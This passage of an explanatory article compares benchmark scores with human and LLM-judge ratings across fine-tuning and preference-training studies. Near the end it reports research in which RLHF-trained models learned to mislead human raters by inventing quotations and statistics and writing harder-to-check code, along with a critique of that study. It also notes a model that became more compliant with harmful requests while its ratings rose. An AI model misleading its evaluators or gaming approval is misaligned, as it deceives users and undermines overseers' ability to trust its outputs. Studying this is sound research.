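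Zhu also found that a statistical model with several factors predicted the work benchmarks slightly better, explaining 81% of the variation, but another family of prediction methods reversed that result. One overall index may miss real differences between the benchmarks, but any such differences are small compared with what the benchmarks share.

A factor that looks like general intelligence in models' test scores may largely reflect their number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed an older set of 4,395 open models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems. It used no human ratings. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and model size predicted about 47% of the differences in models' scores on that factor.

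The thesis also proposes including model size in the factor analysis, and claims that this removes the dominant factor. With size included, the largest factor fell to 41% of the shared variation, and the second accounted for 36%. But an analysis that left size out and only rescaled the scores, so that they could follow an S-shaped curve, gave almost the same split of 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have removed the dominant factor. The link between size and performance is much better established than the claim that size explains the dominant factor.

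### How size and release date make benchmarks agree

Two benchmarks can agree because some third variable affects both. Suppose developers release three models a year, and each year's models beat all of the previous year's both on an exam and in votes, but within each year the exam and the votes rank the three models in exactly opposite orders.

| Year of release | Places in the exam | Places in the votes |
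|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2025 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 2024 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The rank correlation over all nine models is 0.8, and all of that agreement comes from the differences between years.

Researchers can estimate how much agreement is left after removing a third variable. If r is the correlation between exam scores and votes, and e and v are their correlations with release date, the remaining correlation is

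(r − e × v) / √((1 − e²)(1 − v²))

Suppose exam scores and votes each have a correlation of 0.8 with release date. Date alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, between them. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the correlation after adjusting for date is only 0.17. If the observed correlation is 0.90, the adjusted correlation is 0.72, which would be good evidence that exam scores and votes are also correlated among models of the same age.

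The BIG-Bench Hard study made a similar adjustment for size. It drew a curve through each task's scores to show how well a model of a given size usually does, then compared how far each model scored above or below the curve on different tasks. The average correlation between tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but models that are good for their size on one task still tend to be good for their size on others.

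Developers of the best current models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. Date predicted about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Release date and size together, without any benchmark results, predicted 46% of the variation in scores on the four work benchmarks. Adjusting for date reduced the dominant factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the data are compatible with a large effect of date or with none.

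Agreement between test scores and judgements is real even when it comes from model size or release date. Larger and newer models usually are better, so someone deciding whether to replace a two-year-old assistant can rely on either kind of score. Release date also reflects many separate improvements, including better training data and post-training, and adjusting for date removes the effects of all of them. The adjusted results compare models that were available at the same time, which is the comparison most buyers need.

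The 23 models in Liu and colleagues' comparison include seven with 70 to 72 billion parameters, so size can't explain the differences among them.

| Model | Released | Arena rank | IFEval | MixEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 37 | 92.2 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 51 | 87.3 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 56 | 87.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 65 | 84.1 | 57.0 |
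| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 73 | 83.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | February 2024 | 92 | 61.8 | 45.7 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | November 2023 | 119 | 61.7 | 44.7 |

Across these seven models, IFEval scores and release date each have a rank correlation of 0.96 with Arena's order. Newer models may win votes because they follow instructions better, or developers may have improved instruction following and everything else at the same time. We can't tell from seven models which explanation is right. The training experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues points to the second, since rewarding a model only for obeying constraints raised its IFEval score but lowered its appeal to an LLM judge.

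Two models of about the same age can have nearly equal test scores and very different ratings. OpenAI released this version of GPT-4o in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1 70B came out. They both scored 62.2 on MixEval, and they scored 87.8 and 87.9 on IFEval. Arena's voters put GPT-4o 17th and Llama 3.1 70B 56th, even after the adjustment for style.

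## What changes when the same base model is trained in different ways?

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly equal test scores and very different ratings, but their developers also built them differently in almost every way. A more controlled comparison uses several assistants trained from the same base model, so that they have the same size and start with the same stored knowledge. Any real difference between their scores must then come from post-training. Size and base model quality also can't make two benchmarks agree, because they are the same for every assistant.

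Models trained from the same base are likely to know nearly the same things, so their knowledge scores will be similar and chance can easily reorder them. The correlation between test scores and voters' ratings would therefore tend to be lower than among unrelated models, even if voters cared a lot about knowledge. Post-training can also change a model's test score without changing what it knows, by training it to answer in the format that the marking program accepts.

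### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training LLaMA and the older GPT-2 on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. Then 71 crowd workers compared these imitators' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

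The imitation models did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. The researchers trained a second set of models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of that test.

| Model | Base model | Trained on ChatGPT conversations | Trained on short questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

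ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation did not improve the models' scores on MMLU or a coding test, however much data the researchers added. Using a larger base model raised both the test scores and the ratings.

The LLaMA models trained to imitate ChatGPT mainly learned its style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the same prompts again. GPT-4 described 57% of LLaMA's replies as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of the imitation model's. In one published example, the imitation model explains the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but the explanation is completely wrong. A crowd worker would need some training in the subject to notice the error.

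The drop from 20 to 15 probably overstates how much knowledge the 13B model lost. A reply to a Natural Questions item counts as correct only if it exactly matches a stored answer, so a model that has learned to chat can lose points by adding words to a correct answer. The gain from 20 to 27 supports this reading, because 6,000 examples can't contain many of the facts in the test, but they can teach a model to reply in a few words. The experiment is good evidence that imitation added little knowledge, but weaker evidence that it removed any. Gudibande and colleagues also caution that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, and that they tried only supervised fine-tuning.

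### Fourteen versions of LLaMA 13B

A month later, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) published a broader comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of 12 public datasets and two mixtures of them, then gave all 14 versions the same tests. For the judged score they used AlpacaEval, which did not yet adjust for answer length. GPT-4 compared each version's answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

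| Training data | Average length of its answers, in tokens | MMLU | Coding test | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 28.6 | – |
| Flan V2: existing language tasks | 31 | 50.6 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| SuperNI: existing language tasks | 39 | 49.7 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Open Assistant: conversations written by people | 213 | 43.3 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca: answers written by GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
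| ShareGPT: shared chatbot conversations | 358 | 49.3 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

Training on Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score and the worst AlpacaEval score of the 14 versions of the base model. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.00. With so few versions, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

Other objective tests gave very different results. The rank correlation with AlpacaEval is 0.83 for the coding test, which a program marks by running the code, and −0.74 for TyDiQA, which asks questions about a passage in one of 11 languages. The likely reason is that the two tests favour answers of different lengths. Writing a program takes a fairly long reply, and versions trained on answers of 30 or 40 tokens did badly at it. TyDiQA's score falls when a reply contains words that the reference answer lacks, which penalises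 versions that have learned to write at length. Wang and colleagues suggest another cause for the TyDiQA result, that most of the datasets contain little text in languages other than English. Under either explanation, a version that a judge prefers can score higher on one objective test and lower on another.

Versions that gave longer, more varied answers tended to get higher scores from the judge. The correlation between a version's AlpacaEval score and the average number of different tokens in its replies was 0.96. The ShareGPT version had the highest win rate and an MMLU score only 1.3 points below the best, so a version could score well with the judge without giving up much knowledge.

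Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ShareGPT data raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score by seven points, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had found no gain from similar data. Gudibande and colleagues showed the model five solved examples before each MMLU question, while Wang and colleagues showed it none. A base model can pick up the answer format from the examples, which leaves less for fine-tuning to add. The seven-point gain may therefore reflect a better grasp of how to answer rather than more knowledge of the subjects, although the two training set-ups also differed in other ways.

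On AlpacaEval, changing the training data could outweigh a large difference in size. The 13B version trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of its comparisons, while a 65B LLaMA trained on the broader mixture won 61.8%. On MMLU, the 65B model scored higher, 59.2 to 49.3.

Wang and colleagues also had 18 researchers and students rate four models' answers to 332 instructions. The raters marked an answer as acceptable if it followed the instruction, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. A 65B model trained only on human-written data gave acceptable answers more often than a 7B model trained on the mixture that included GPT answers. Yet GPT-4 gave the 7B model the higher win rate, 48.6% to 43.4%. The smaller model's acceptable answers were presumably more appealing than the larger model's.

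### Adding preference optimization

The 2023 experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. Feuer and colleagues measured the effect of adding preference optimization afterward. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on three datasets, then trained each resulting model on about 60,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Their knowledge score combines ten tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so it covers reasoning as well as facts.

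| First training set | Knowledge, before and after DPO | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

All three versions scored slightly lower on knowledge and higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge grades the answers. The knowledge scores have margins of error of about half a point, so the losses of 1.0 to 1.8 points are probably real. The changes in instruction following are well within their margins of about 3.5 points.

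The first training set affected the objective scores more than DPO did. Before DPO, the Magpie version scored lower than the Tülu version on knowledge, instruction following and safety, but its Arena-Hard score was four times as high. After DPO, the gap on Arena-Hard grew to 28 points. Feuer and colleagues used the Magpie version with DPO in their test of LLM judges, where they rewrote its answers with false facts and sarcasm.

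Feuer and colleagues also applied four other preference methods to the UltraChat version. The five methods' ranking on knowledge was almost the reverse of their ranking on Arena-Hard, with a rank correlation of −0.9. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7) and the lowest knowledge score (21.3). ORPO scored 11.5 on Arena-Hard, and its knowledge score of 23.6 was slightly higher than that of the version without preference training, so preference training doesn't always reduce knowledge. The direction of the Arena-Hard gains is more certain than their size, because the paper gives two scores for the UltraChat version before preference training, 9.2 and 4.4.

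In supervised fine-tuning, larger datasets were associated with better knowledge, instruction following and safety. Arena-Hard was the only exception. Models trained on narrow datasets also did poorly, sometimes even in the field the data covered. A version trained on 400,000 mathematics examples scored 3.3 on mathematics, while one trained on four million varied examples scored 10.7. Because the second dataset was also ten times larger, it is hard to attribute the higher score to variety alone.

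### Ten agents and one base model

The most recent comparison, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), uses human votes and a much newer base model. Ten AI agents, each running on a different leading model, post-trained the same open base model from NVIDIA, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 to spend on calls to AI models, and chose its own data and methods. The researchers told it only one thing about the evaluation, that they would test the result on unseen data and with human raters.

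The researchers ran 20 benchmarks, 16 of capability and four of safety. NVIDIA's own post-trained version, called NVIDIA Instruct, served as a reference, with its reasoning mode switched off. To put different benchmarks on one scale, they calculated

progress = 100 × (model's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base model's score)

A model's progress on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the base model's score and NVIDIA Instruct's that it closes. On GPQA Diamond, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA Instruct scored 66.0, and the model that GPT-6 Astra trained scored 46.0, so that model closed 31.4 of the 51.4 points, or 61%. A model's overall progress is its median progress over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than ten points.

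The human ratings came from blind votes in which visitors compared answers to their own questions, as on Arena. Voting took place online and at a conference on language models, so many voters probably knew the field well. Of the 1,291 valid votes, only the 795 from comparisons without web search counted towards the ratings. The researchers calculated the ratings both with and without style control.

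| Agent that trained the model | Progress | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2026 | Rating | Rating with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 69.0 | 20.0 | 1,161 | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 61.5 | 11.2 | 1,043 | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 54.8 | 0.0 | 992 | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 66.7 | 6.7 | 1,064 | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 59.2 | 6.7 | 983 | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 60.6 | 0.0 | 962 | 982 |
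| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 65.3 | 10.4 | 967 | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 70.9 | 66.7 | 913 | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 59.8 | 0.0 | 936 | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 57.9 | 10.0 | 796 | 887 |
| NVIDIA Instruct (reference) | 100% | 64.3 | 21.7 | 1,182 | 1,094 |

The rank correlation between progress and ratings was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be chance, so both values are only narrowly distinguishable from zero. The standard approximation gives a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9 for the 0.73 correlation.

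LLM judges score three of the 12 benchmarks behind the progress figure (WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge), so part of that agreement is between people and these judges. When progress is measured as the median of the other nine, its correlation with the unadjusted ratings falls to about 0.53, which could be due to chance. Individual benchmarks varied much more.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What marks it | Rank correlation with ratings |
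|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Real users' requests | An LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Mostly technical requests | An LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | A program | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | An answer key | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | An answer key | 0.26 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | An answer key | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | An answer key | −0.30 |

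As in the LLaMA experiment, scores on a coding test agreed well with preferences, but scores on a broad multiple-choice exam did not. The LLM judge on WildBench ranked the models in nearly the same order as the voters did.

Muse Spark 1.3 trained a model that had the best scores on both MMLU-Pro and AIME 2026 but came eighth of ten with voters, or ninth without style control. It trained the model on long worked solutions, and the model's correct answers to competition problems took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. The voting site allowed 2,048 tokens for a whole answer, so voters never saw the model use as much reasoning as it typically needed for a hard mathematics problem. In 8.6% of the model's answers, the reasoning used up the limit and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

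This model is also the main reason AIME's correlation is so low. Among the other nine, the correlation is about 0.45. All nine scored 20% or less on the 30-problem test, and three scored zero, so AIME did little to separate them. The correlation of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence about whether voters value mathematical skill in general.

### Scores that measured the last line

The model that Step 5 Preview trained scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing would score 25%. The scoring program can only read answers that end with a line such as "Answer: C". Each model answered the 198 questions with the options in eight different orders, giving 1,584 answers, and this model left out the line in 1,504 of them. Its score means that about 36 of the 80 readable answers were correct, or roughly 45%, which is close to the best overall score among the ten models.

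The Muse-trained model scored 10.3%. It left 1,335 answers without the line the program needed, often because its reasoning had not finished. It was right on about 66% of the answers the program could read, the same as NVIDIA Instruct's score. The readable answers may have been to easier questions, so neither percentage is a fair replacement for the official score. But both official scores greatly understate how many questions the models could answer correctly.

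These failures may also have made the GPQA rankings match the voters' rankings more closely. They put the Muse- and Step-trained models in the bottom three on GPQA, and voters had also ranked both in the bottom three. If the program had accepted every clear answer, the Muse-trained model would probably have ranked much higher, and the correlation of 0.77 would have been lower.

### What went with a high rating

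When voters compared two answers of different lengths, 72% of the decisive votes went to the longer one. That share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times the length of the shorter one, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times the length. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained came last with voters, and 21% of its answers were shorter than 150 characters, or about two lines of text.

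Formatting mattered as well as length. In the style-control calculation, the coefficients were 0.29 for list items, 0.22 for bold text and 0.17 for length, though these estimates are rough because they come from only 795 votes. On Arena in 2024, length had by far the largest coefficient. Style control cut the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 points to 208 but changed their order little, so length and formatting explain only part of the ratings.

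The last stage of training was more closely related to ratings than to test scores. Models from the six agents that finished with preference optimization have an average style-controlled rating of 1,024, compared with 940 for models from the four that finished with supervised fine-tuning. Average benchmark progress was 49% for the first group and 44% for the second. This fits Feuer and colleagues' finding that preference training has its largest effect on judged scores, but the comparison is only suggestive because the agents chose their own methods and also differed in their data. The amount of training seems to have mattered little. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21 between GPU time and ratings, and of −0.01 between GPU time and progress.

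### Training on the votes

In a second stage, each agent received between 213 and 276 comparisons, all those that included its own model, with the questions, both answers and the votes. It then had three more days to improve the model. The researchers ran the 20 benchmarks again and held a second round of voting, in which 1,096 votes counted. Voters never compared the old and new models directly, so the researchers measured the gap between each one and NVIDIA Instruct, which was included in both rounds.

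| Agent that trained the model | Style-controlled rating minus NVIDIA Instruct's | Change | Median answer, in tokens | Change in progress, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −207 → −35 | +172 | 61 → 508 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | −160 → −62 | +98 | 326 → 322 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −92 → −24 | +68 | 342 → 460 | −18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −156 → −96 | +60 | 269 → 375 | +3 |
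| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −113 → −68 | +45 | 358 → 382 | +3 |
| Grok 4.7 | −56 → −46 | +10 | 454 → 401 | −1 |
| GLM-5.3 | −70 → −61 | +9 | 523 → 414 | −2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1 → +7 | +6 | 519 → 305 | +11 |
| Kimi K3 | −112 → −125 | −13 | 394 → 468 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −69 → −83 | −14 | 335 → 322 | +4 |

Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct or further ahead of it, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. That median is uncertain because every gap depends on NVIDIA Instruct's rating. NVIDIA Instruct joined the first round of voting late, and its rating in that round had an interval from 990 to 1,200. If that rating was 30 points too high, most of the typical gain would disappear. But the same error would shift all ten gaps equally, so it can't explain why the DeepSeek-trained model gained so much more than the others.

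The DeepSeek-trained model's typical answer became eight times as long, and its rating rose by 172 points even after adjusting for length. People may have wanted the added content, or the adjustment may have been too small for such a large change. The Step-trained model gained 98 points while its median answer stayed almost exactly the same length, which is clearer evidence that something besides length matters. The Astra-trained model cut its median answer by about 40% and kept its position.

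The experiment doesn't show that the votes caused the gains, since every agent also had extra time and computing power. Nine agents used the comparisons in training. Four turned them into preference pairs, four had their models imitate answers that people had preferred, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own corrected answers. MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on the comparisons, and its model still gained 68 points.

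Test scores barely moved, with a median change in progress of two points. The rank correlation between the change in a model's progress and the change in its rating was −0.19, with an approximate interval from −0.7 to 0.5. A sample of ten models is too small to rule out a moderate link, but there is no sign that the models that improved most on tests also gained most in voter ratings. The correlation between progress and style-controlled ratings also fell, from 0.72 in the first stage to 0.30. WildBench scores still correlated fairly well with voter ratings, at 0.79.

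The 18-point fall in the MiniMax-trained model's progress was largely another format failure. On GPQA Diamond, the model left out the answer line 80 times in the first stage and 1,435 times in the second, and its score dropped from 48.3% to 4.7%. Among the answers that the program could read, about 51% were correct in the first stage and 50% in the second. The model was probably as good at science as before, and voters liked it better, despite its much lower official score.

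That model also became less safe. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents had no instructions about safety. Voters who ask ordinary questions can't notice this kind of change, so the rating could still rise.

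## Why can training raise ratings without raising knowledge?

When several assistants share a base model, training can change their ratings a great deal while their test scores stay nearly level. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Give each language model two quantities on a scale from 0 to 100. K is its knowledge, and P is its presentation, which covers how clear and pleasant its answers are and how well they fit the request. Then

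test score = K + noise

rating = wK + (1 − w)P + noise

where w is the weight that raters give to knowledge, between 0 and 1.

Suppose w is 0.6 and there is no noise. A model with a K of 70 and a P of 50 gets a rating of 62, while a model with a K of 60 and a P of 80 gets 68. The second model has less knowledge but a higher rating, even though these raters care more about knowledge than about presentation. Training that lowered a model's K by two points and raised its P by ten would raise its rating by 2.8 points. Feuer and colleagues saw this pattern when preference optimization slightly lowered their models' knowledge scores and raised their Arena-Hard scores.

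### The same raters, a different correlation

If K and P vary independently and there is no noise, the correlation between test scores and ratings is

w × s / √(w²s² + (1 − w)²)

where s is the spread of knowledge among the models divided by the spread of presentation, with both spreads measured as standard deviations.

| Spread of knowledge compared with presentation | Correlation when w = 0.6 |
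|---|---|
| Three times as large | 0.98 |
| Equal | 0.83 |
| Half as large | 0.60 |
| A fifth as large | 0.29 |

The raters value knowledge equally in every row. The correlation falls only because the models differ less in what they know, so presentation accounts for more of the variation in their ratings.

This explains much of the apparent conflict between the earlier results. Comparisons of very unequal models belong near the top of the table, and comparisons of assistants built on the same base model near the bottom. For example, MixEval's correlation with Arena fell from 0.82 across Liu and colleagues' 23 models to 0.51 among the top 12. The formula produces that drop if w stays at 0.6 and s shrinks only from about 0.95 to 0.4. Noise makes the drop steeper, because random error stays the same size while the real differences get smaller.

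A weak correlation within one family of models is therefore poor evidence that raters ignore knowledge. Raters also don't have to value knowledge highly to produce a strong correlation across many models. The correlation in the first row of the table would still be 0.89 if w were only 0.4.

### What the formula leaves out

K and P are rarely independent. Developers with the most money and skill tend to improve both, and if K and P had a correlation of 0.5, the figure in the second row would rise from 0.83 to 0.92. Among versions of one base model, the correlation may be negative, because training that improves presentation can reduce knowledge. If it were −0.5, the figure in the last row would fall from 0.29 to −0.23, and versions with higher test scores would tend to get lower ratings.

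Test scores also depend on presentation. For example, the models that left out the answer line lost most of their GPQA marks. And w varies by task, since voters weigh knowledge differently when judging a poem than when judging a tax calculation.

The most serious omission is that raters can't see K, the model's knowledge. They can only judge how knowledgeable an answer looks. Training can raise a rating by making the model's knowledge easier to use, which helps the user, or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

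### Is post-training only about style?

The strongest version of the view that post-training changes only P is that K is fixed before post-training starts. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during its initial training on text, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to teach those formats.

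"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on just 1,000 prompts and answers. The researchers took 750 of these from online forums and similar sites and wrote the other 250 by hand. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

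The experiment shows a little training can produce a well-liked assistant. But its main results are all judgements of open-ended answers, so they can't show whether the 1,000 examples brought out everything the base model could do on an exam.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a post-trained model write a reply, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were words such as "However" and "Remember", as well as refusals and warnings. Names and facts usually appeared where the two models agreed. The differences also shrank as a reply went on.

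Another explanation for that last result is that the base model had a good deal of help, because it was continuing a reply that the post-trained model had begun. A few different tokens can also matter a lot. If 7% of tokens differ in a 300-token reply, the reply could have gone differently in about 21 places, and in the warfarin example a single word turns safe advice into dangerous advice. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that both studies show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree.

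In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling and accuracy rose steadily with more data. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

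One of their side results supports a weaker version of this claim. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's stated cut-off date. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and a version trained to reason in steps answered 32%, although its training data contained none of the events. The extra correct answers must have come from better guessing or from facts that the base model had picked up but could not produce when asked.

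Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to "have" an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this by the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Any training data or prompts in the program count towards its length. A shorter program means that more of what the task requires is already in the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers used the shortest programs they could find for mathematics, translation and instruction following.

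For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong results. Base models could also reach strong results, but sometimes only with programs gigabytes in size. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

This partly supports both sides. The base model makes high scores possible, and post-training makes them easy to reach. But a gigabyte of instructions holds far more information than a choice of format, and post-training may have added some of that information to the weights instead of uncovering what was already there. The distinction hardly matters to users, because they can't supply that much instruction with each question.

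Post-training can also make a model worse at using what it knows. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models at different stages of training and altered their internals to find the cause of the differences. The models' internal representation of a text stayed broadly intact, as hypothesised, but post-training changed how the models used it when asked about the text. The change involved weights in the early layers as well as the output format, and it affected the quality of the models' judgements. In some models, less of the relevant information reached the point where the answer begins.

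The evidence suggests that post-training mostly changes which of its abilities a model uses and how reliably it uses them, but it can also teach new skills with enough examples. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant view is still that fine-tuning mainly brings out existing abilities.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Fine-tuning data often contain facts that the base model never learned, especially if people or a stronger model wrote the answers. In the imitation experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, such data gave models ChatGPT's style but not its factual knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what happens when a model does learn the new facts.

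They used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples and sampled many answers. The model never produced the correct answer to 36% of the questions, and they counted those facts as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each set, and tested the resulting models on other questions.

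The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Learning them also did harm. Across all the training runs, test accuracy closely followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown

where "known" and "unknown" are the numbers of such examples the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Suppose half of a training set is unknown facts. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%. It would have learned more facts and would answer fewer new questions correctly.

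| Training set | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, after 50 passes | On facts it had always got right, stopped early | On those facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| A natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Only unknown facts | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

In the last row, fine-tuning made the model lose over 40% of the answers it had reliably given before. Gekhman and colleagues interpret such errors as hallucinations. The training seems to teach the model to state things it has no basis for, and the model then does this even on questions it could have answered correctly.

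The last row is an extreme case, and 50 passes through the data is a lot. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping after 5 to 10 passes avoided nearly all of the drop in accuracy, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. With the natural mixture, even 50 passes lowered accuracy by less than two points. The researchers collected no ratings, but their results suggest how K could fall a little while P rises. Developers train a model on confident, well-written answers, and it copies the confidence on subjects where it lacks the facts.

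### When approval is the target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. If raters miss some errors, the model can earn more reward either by answering correctly more often or by making wrong answers look correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happens.

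The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. During training, substitutes for human raters determined the rewards. For the reading task, these were reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests.

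| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. The models had learned to invent quotations and statistics to support their answers and to argue for them more consistently. The programs had become harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the simple tests that people wrote.

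In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code for the reading task cut the texts so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models received none of the text, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time and optimized its argument instead.

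They then repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full texts, a newer base model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the other changes but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full texts explains most of the gain. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although cuts affected roughly a third of the programming problems.

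Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original study greatly overstates the effect in ordinary training. That seems right for tasks where the model can find the answer and the reward can detect it. If neither is possible, training can only make the model more persuasive. Many real votes are closer to this case, because people asking about an unfamiliar subject often have no source to check the answer against. The human results are still good evidence that people can be persuaded this way, but we can't tell from the experiment how often normal training produces such a model.

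### The price of warmth

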